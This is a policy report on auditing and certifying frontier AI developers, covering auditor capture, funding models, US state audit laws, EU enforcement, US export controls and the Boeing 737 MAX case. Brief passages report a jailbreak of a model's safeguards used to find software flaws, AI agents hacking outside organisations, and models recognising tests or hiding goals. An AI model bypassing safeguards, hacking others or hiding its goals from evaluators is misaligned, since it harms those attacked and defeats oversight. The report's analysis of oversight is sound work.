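Embedding auditors in companies could strengthen the social ties that Gyges warns about. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, join the staff for Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Contact with a developer's staff therefore helps evaluators understand the developer but also threatens their impartiality.

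The Gujarat results give some reason for optimism, since auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed, whatever their existing relationships with the plants. But those auditors spent only about a day at a plant on each visit, while METR's team has desks at Anthropic. Rotating the team would limit how close it becomes to Anthropic's staff, although each new team would need time to learn the systems.

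Rotation also requires spare people, and there are few. Gyges reports that METR has about 35 employees, of whom six now have access inside Anthropic. Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction work directly on evaluations. That seems too pessimistic, because METR's website names 25 technical staff. Even so, a few people cannot follow everything at a company that employs thousands. Chiodo would want an audit team to match the development team role for role. That may be necessary for judging a whole company, but a smaller team can test a sample of specific claims, as Gujarat's back-checkers did when they repeated only a fifth of the readings.

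Qualified people can earn far more elsewhere, according to Krywko. METR's *Careers* page offers "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", but base salary excludes shares. Shares in a fast-growing developer can be worth a great deal, and an independent evaluator cannot offer them to its staff without creating a conflict of interest. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless describes strong interest from candidates, so a well-funded and well-known evaluator can recruit. Smaller evaluators may find it harder. Salaries also create a less obvious conflict of interest, because an evaluator's employee who hopes to work for a developer one day has a reason not to antagonise it.

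### Four ways to pay

An evaluator can get its money from the developer, a pooled levy on the industry, philanthropy or the state. Each source has different weaknesses.

| Who pays | Example | Main advantage | How an unwelcome finding could cost the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Gujarat's plants before the trial, and Nvidia | Money is available whenever there is work to do | The developer hires someone else |
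| A pooled levy | The trial's central pool is the closest model | No developer can withhold the fee | The developers press whoever runs the pool |
| Philanthropy | METR | The developer pays no fee | Donors with a stake in the developer stop giving |
| The state | The European AI Office's contract with METR | Funding does not depend on developers or donors | A government that wants its developers to win cuts the budget |

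The easiest arrangement is for the developer to pay the checker. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Reliable fees would help with the staff shortage. The developer could also pay before anyone knows the result, as New York's attorney general required for credit ratings in 2008. But the checker would still have a reason to please the developer if it wanted another contract.

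A levy would remove that pressure if the law fixed each developer's share. New York already plans to charge large developers for the running costs of its new AI office, so the idea is politically possible. In the Gujarat trial, the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial does not show that an industry would willingly pay. If contributions were voluntary, a single developer could seriously damage the pool by leaving, because there are so few frontier developers.

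Philanthropy allowed METR to start work before any law required it, but donors have no duty to keep funding it. State funding can come with legal powers that donors lack, though it does not guarantee a good check. Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors because government inspections seemed to have failed to enforce pollution standards.

Changing who pays will achieve little while the developer still picks the evaluator and controls its access. METR already takes no money from Anthropic, yet Anthropic decides whether to invite METR back. A levy would do more good if whoever ran it also assigned the evaluators. An independent body could choose among the teams with the right expertise. Choosing at random would be unwise with so few qualified teams, since it might send experts on biological weapons to look for misalignment. The body could also send a second team to repeat some of the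 tests, or to review the same evidence if there were no tests to repeat.

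## What do the new rules on AI auditors require?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year, but they may choose their own. California has created an approval scheme and a register for auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Legislators in New York and Washington have drafted stricter rules. Six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. No American law yet assigns an auditor to an AI developer or pays auditors from a common pool.

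### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. In *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The audit requirement applies to the same large developers as California's SB 53.

Each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. That section closely follows SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal use and misleading statements. The audit does not have to cover the duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

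The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and include the lead auditor's signature.

An audit like this would probably have settled the facts in the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, because an auditor with the unredacted documents could have checked whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers privately.

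The gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers would have been harder to find. The Act entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, which clearly includes unredacted documents but may not include live systems for testing. Developers may also make auditors read everything on the premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Those limits are sensible for files on weapons tests, but an auditor without copies will find it harder to defend an unfavourable finding that the company disputes.

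The Act sets few conditions on who can be an auditor. An audit firm must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. No state body approves the choice of auditor, so developers will pick and pay their auditors much as Gujarat's plants did before the trial. Illinois also doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, whereas Gujarat made plants do so every three years.

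Auditors also have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name for a body of professional rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting. Those rules would help an AI auditor decide how many records to sample, but not judge whether a safeguard against biological weapons is good enough.

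The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the report. The developer makes the redactions, and may do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Yet the Act exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

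A pre-enactment version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's site lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get the audit done. DLA Piper gives the same amounts for the final Act. If each missed audit counted as one violation, a company that missed five would face at most $13 million.

A company that does badly in an audit it commissions faces no automatic consequence. It does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations or delay a release. But breaking its own framework is also a violation, and the published report would help the Attorney General find one. The law firm Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators". This gives developers a good reason to fix problems before the audit, but also an incentive to choose an auditor who words findings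 gently.

Cooley notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to undergo similar independent audits of how they manage risk, though that law is not specific to AI.

### California approves auditors but requires no audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of AI systems, have enough technical experts, manage their conflicts of interest and stay free of the developer's control. IVOs may charge market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, for example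 over misrepresentations in their audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

This is accreditation, although the law does not call it that. But no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to build or release a model. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

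Earlier versions of the bill went further. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards.

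The enacted law has neither the certificates nor the commission. If an AI system causes harm, an audit under a standard identified through the new scheme is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Dropping the presumption gives developers less reason to hire an IVO. It also limits the damage a lenient IVO could do, because a certificate granted too easily could have made it harder for injured people to win in court.

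The second law covers anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the agency. A check on whether OpenAI had followed its SB 53 framework would probably count as such an audit, but METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is moving probably would not, because it did not examine controls that the law requires.

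Registered auditors may not check their own work or take on a client if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had a major role in its subject matter as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but the enacted version bars individuals only from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

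Registration is much weaker than accreditation. Auditors describe their own methods and qualifications, and the agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse them. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register. Auditors have to explain in their reports what they could not assess and where their evidence or access was insufficient. But they give those reports to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish them.

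Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

### Proposals in New York, Virginia and Congress

New York's proposal comes closest to addressing the criticisms of Illinois's rules. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would add an annual outside check to the RAISE Act. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) has the same text, and the Assembly sent it to a committee on 29 July. Neither bill had become law by then.

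A "third party verifier" would report on four things:

- whether the developer had complied with its framework
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail to make compliance easier to assess
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful
- whether its statements to the public or officials about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings

The second item addresses vague frameworks, a problem that Illinois mostly does not address. A developer with a vague framework could easily pass an Illinois audit, because a vague promise is hard to break. The developer might also pass in New York, but the verifier would have to point out the vagueness.

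Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, they could use only verifiers accredited by the state's new AI office. The office would have to adopt rules by July 2028 on expertise, conflicts of interest and how much access developers must give verifiers. It could also bar a verifier's staff from joining a frontier developer for some time after they leave, the protection California dropped.

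Officials could read the full report on request. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, which would make it harder for a company to present a poor result as a good one.

Virginia has only required a study. Under the law SB 384, state officials will evaluate whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what effects it would have, according to DLA Piper.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June. DLA Piper still described it as a draft in late July. According to an analysis of a Californian bill, *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), the federal draft would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs and would require each large developer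 to retain one twice a year. The IVO would check compliance with the law and assess whether the developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. It would have access to unredacted materials, records and staff.

Anthropic published its own proposal in the same month. It would require developers, within six months of a law taking effect, to start regularly engaging at least one qualified evaluator to assess the risks and publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. The evaluator would judge the report's reasoning and redactions, much as reviewers do under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators and fund them directly or from a pool, so that none depends on a single developer.

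The table compares the state measures with the congressional draft.

| Question | Illinois (law) | California (two laws) | New York (bills) | Congress (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | Large developers | Nobody | Large developers | Large developers |
| Who does it? | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A registered auditor, if the audit concerns compliance with state law | A third party with no financial stake, and from 2029 an accredited one | A licensed IVO |
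| Against what? | One section of the Act, including the duty to follow the company's own framework | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | The company's own framework | The law, and whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate |
| How often? | Every year | No set interval | Every year | Twice a year |
| Who sees the report? | The state and the public, both with redactions | The client | The state in full on request, and the public in summary | The federal center, which would publish combined findings |
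| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | The agency designates IVOs and keeps the register | The state's AI office, from 2029 | The federal center |
| What follows a bad finding? | The Attorney General can sue if the company broke the law | Nothing automatic | The Attorney General can sue if the company broke the law | The center can refer the case to the Attorney General or another agency |

The first Illinois audits will probably come from firms that no state has approved. Developers there will need auditors from January 2028, but California has until that same month to finish its criteria for IVOs, so few if any auditors will have that status in time. New York would not require accreditation for another year. The methods used in these first audits may become the "best practices" that later auditors have to follow.

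Federal law could also replace part of the Illinois system. A developer may comply with a federal law or guidance document instead if the state has designated it as equivalent. Among other conditions, the federal document must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. A federal law with weak audit requirements should therefore not qualify, though Congress could still override state laws directly.

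### The White House accord and its deadlines

The companies' promise to the White House takes effect much sooner than any of these laws. The six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord's four commitments had no dates until the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December.

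By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The timing is awkward because the auditor is due a month before the standards. The auditor could spend January studying the company's systems, but if it advised on the standards instead, it would later be checking the company against rules it had helped write.

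The timetable sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for finishing the audit. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law. But a company that falsely announced that it had hired an auditor might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Some companies may have little left to do under the accord. OpenAI says its agreements with four outside assessors already fulfil it. If that is right, a company can meet the accord without anyone checking whether it follows its own framework, which would be an auditor's main task in Illinois or New York.

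Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, calls this kind of freedom a "giant loophole". Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not specify who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement.

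Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses, and the minimum qualifications she recommends would probably favour firms like hers over newer ones. But her factual point does not depend on this commercial interest, and California's legislators evidently shared part of her concern, since AB 1405 forbids auditors to check their own work. She also concedes that neither assurance firms nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Her argument therefore supports using mixed teams and disclosing conflicts of interest more strongly than it supports hiring Schellman.

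### Why accreditation needs an agreed standard

Accreditation is routine in many other fields. A laboratory that tests drinking water for lead, for example, can apply to a national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Assessors check the laboratory against an international standard for testing laboratories. They examine its equipment, records and staff, watch people carry out tests, and return periodically to check that the work still meets the standard. The laboratory also measures the same sample as several other laboratories and compares results. If one of them reports half as much lead as the others, it has to find out why. The accreditation covers only the tests that the assessors examined, so a laboratory accredited to test for lead cannot claim that its tests for bacteria are accredited too.

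This system relies on a method for measuring lead that everyone accepts and a regulator's limit on how much lead is allowed. Assessors need the method to tell a competent laboratory from a careless one, and the limit makes it possible to judge from an accurate measurement whether the water is acceptable.

An accreditor could already test whether an auditor can check records properly. It could give several auditors the same set of documents, with a missed deadline hidden in them, or ask a developer to switch off a classifier on one test platform and see which auditors notice. It could not yet test whether an auditor can verify a claim that a model has no dangerous goals, because no accepted method can settle that claim. Developers and governments also haven't agreed on how much risk may remain after the safeguards are in place.

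The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations used this gap to oppose AB 1405. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called today's system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard audit procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. If they are right, that is at least as good a reason to build those things as to wait. Auditors will also have little reason to invest in common methods until somebody requires audits.

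The harder problem is who should write the standard. California's abandoned commission would have had seven members under the June version of SB 813. The Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The Chamber was probably right about expertise, since the bill covered AI in hospitals and banks as well as at frontier developers. But a standard that took many years to write would describe models that developers had long since replaced. The enacted law relies instead on working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

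Existing standards cover part of what an AI audit needs. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how organisations should manage their AI systems, and accredited firms already certify companies against it. A certificate shows that a company has a process for dealing with risk, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is low. Desai describes a newer scheme that combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. Frequent retesting is a good way to keep up with fast-changing systems, at least for properties that tests can measure.

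Another proposal is an industry standards body modelled on financial self-regulation. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit, writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Brokers who deal with the public generally must join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules. An equivalent for AI could draw on the engineers who know the systems best and could revise its standards faster than a legislature could change the law. President Trump has announced a federal self-regulatory framework for AI, and companies had started work on it by October.

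Copying the finance model would be difficult with so few frontier developers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily control it. In an AI body, two or three companies would supply much of the money and expertise, and they would be tempted to write standards they already meet. A government agency with the power to reject weak standards could counter that, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can in finance, but Congress has not given any agency that power over frontier developers. If membership were voluntary, a company that disliked a ruling could also leave.

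## What could a government certifier do that a private auditor cannot?

A private auditor has only the access that a contract or statute gives it, and can do little more than report what it finds. A government can write the statute, fine a company that withholds documents, and order it to take a model off the market. No Western government has a formal system for certifying frontier models yet, but several already perform some of a certifier's functions. Aviation regulators have run full certification systems for decades, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how such systems can fail.

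### Testing, inspecting, approving and enforcing

Government oversight of a product can involve four separate jobs.

| Job | What officials do | With a new model of car |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measure how the product performs | A state laboratory measures the stopping distance |
| Inspecting | Check how the company works | Officials visit the factory and read its quality records |
| Approving | Decide before sale whether the product meets a standard | An authority keeps the car off the market until its brakes pass |
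| Enforcing | Act when someone breaks the rules | An authority orders a recall or imposes a fine |

Certification goes further than the testing that government institutes do. A tester reports what a model did under certain conditions, while a certifier decides that the model meets a standard and is accountable for that decision. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, but its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it took its present name in February 2025, called the science "too nascent" for evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Testing has improved since then, but models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested.

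### The European Union can recall a model but does not approve one

The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of those models must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

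Most leading developers have chosen to show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Signatories promise to send a report on each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They also promise to have independent outsiders evaluate the model. A developer can skip this evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give outside evaluators free access so they can keep looking for problems.

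The developer still picks the evaluators, and it can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report. The Office's main powers apply afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, according to Lawfare. The law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

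The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers if those are not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalls when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of enforcement.

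That investigation may depend on the Act's scope, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Office also needs to hear about incidents in time. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

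### The United States reviews models voluntarily, up to a point

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer a model for assessment and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

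The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the order still provides what a mandatory system would need most, a government benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

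The Commerce Department also has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models to it before the executive order, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a release without any licensing system. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a few partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable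 way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in the report. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CyberScoop.

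Outsiders cannot tell whether the order was an overreaction. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that such reviews are voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but its inference is reasonable, because a company that has just seen a rival lose its newest product will find such a request hard to refuse. Lutnick's approval of the model still falls short of certification, because no published standard defines what the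 approval meant.

### Britain tests and China approves

The UK's AI Security Institute relies on agreements with developers. It can share its findings, but it has no power to block a model. It has tested several models before release and helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. Its tests have three tiers. Automated tests, including checks and reporting, take one or two weeks. If they turn up something worrying, the institute adds manual work. The deepest assessments, which involve teams of experts and sometimes trials on human volunteers, can take several more weeks.

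China comes closest to approval before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A 2024 technical document set pass marks for the company's own tests, requiring acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 questions. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also questioned models directly.

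China has approved hundreds of services this way, so a state can run such a system on a large scale. But the 31 risks in the document were mostly about content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It is much easier for examiners to judge whether an answer is acceptable than whether a model would evade its developer's control. The rules also leave out models that a company develops and uses but does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

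| | Testing | Inspecting | Approving before release | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Office can test models or appoint experts | It can demand documents and information | No | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal and recall |
| United States (federal) | CAISI and the NSA, by agreement | No general power over frontier developers | Not formally, but officials have asked for delays | Export controls, case by case |
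| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | Only what developers allow | No | The institute has no power to penalise |
| China | Companies test, and officials may test again | Officials can demand explanations of data and algorithms | Yes, for many public services | Officials can order a service to stop |

### What the state adds

A government certifier's clearest advantage is that it can compel a company to hand over information. When Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, METR could only report that the check had been dropped. If the Act covered the activity, an official with the AI Office's powers could demand the figures and fine the company for refusing. A legislature can also give private auditors a right of access, as Illinois has, but they still need the state to enforce it. Even the state may have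 to fight for documents, as California has with OpenAI.

Governments also know things that private evaluators do not. The AI Security Institute notes that modelling a threat in detail often requires highly sensitive information about how attackers work. An intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to break into power stations and what they still lack, so it can test whether a model would provide it. Keeping the test questions secret also makes it harder for developers to train models on them, deliberately or not. A government could clear some private specialists to see the same material, but it would still choose which ones.

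A state can stop a release, whereas an auditor can only publish an unfavourable report or resign. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A government could have this power without certifying anything, as the EU does, but a model would then stay on the market until officials found a problem. Certification keeps a model off the market until the developer has shown enough evidence of safety, which matters most when harm could come too quickly for a recall.

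Officials also answer to legislatures and courts, while a private auditor answers mainly to its client. This is an advantage only if the government publishes its rules and decisions, which the American review system has so far failed to do.

### What could go wrong

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR employs about as many people, but the unit has to cover every provider of general-purpose models in the EU. A government can hire private experts for particular tests, but it needs enough staff of its own to notice when a contractor or a developer is wrong.

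Approval also takes time. Anthropic's Opus model went from version 4.6 in February to 4.8 by the end of June, and developers change safeguards far more often than they rename a model. If officials needed six weeks to review each significant change, they would either delay most releases or approve many of them without a full review. Delay would also reduce safety when the change awaiting approval is a better safeguard. A certifier could limit the problem by examining only changes above some threshold, but then the developer would usually be the first to judge whether a change was significant.

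Politicians could misuse the power to approve models. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives a friendly political party early access, or holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor that the president's family has invested in. It has no evidence that this has happened. But some people suspected retaliation when the Commerce Department singled out Anthropic's models in June, because the Department of Defense had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. Governments can also face political pressure to approve models, especially when they think they are in a race with another country. A law that required written reasons for decisions and allowed a quick appeal to a court would help with both problems, although courts tend to defer to governments on classified matters.

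Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, is less visible than political interference. Officials would depend on a few companies for information and perhaps for their next jobs. Private evaluators have the same problem, but a more candid competitor can damage a captured evaluator's reputation, while a state certifier usually has no competitor.

Secrecy makes each of these problems harder to detect. The White House finalised its review framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen a preview,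 while open-source developers were largely left out. There are good reasons to classify the test questions and the details of attacks, but they do not apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the right of appeal.

A certificate may also reassure people more than it should. If a test cannot distinguish a safe model from one that hides its goals, an official's signature does not make the result more informative. Customers might drop their own precautions, and the developer could point to the certificate after an accident. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic observed that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. It proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. Until governments and developers agree on such a standard, a certifier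 would have to decide case by case what it was certifying.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of these planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots struggled to pull up.

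The FAA had tested, inspected and approved aircraft for decades, but it delegated much of the work to the manufacturers. Boeing employees approved documents on the FAA's behalf while Boeing managed and paid them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people.

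Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and it activated only when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was steep and the g-force was high. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, and dropped the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could set it off. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training said they did not.

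Boeing's estimate of the danger also determined how strict the checks would be. Aviation engineers allow a failure with "major" effects about once in 100,000 flight hours. They allow a "catastrophic" failure no more than about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which allowed a failure rate 10,000 times as high as a catastrophic rating would have, and a design that relied on one sensor. It assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had called the result catastrophic. A US House committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

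Commercial pressure worked in the same direction. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the 737 MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training requirements. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

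The FAA kept the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX throughout. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China's regulator grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did.

### What a certifier of AI could learn from it

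The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that ending delegation and doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American airlines had become remarkably safe under delegation. An AI certifier would have to delegate even more, because developers have most of the expertise and computing power, and it would need to choose which decisions to keep.

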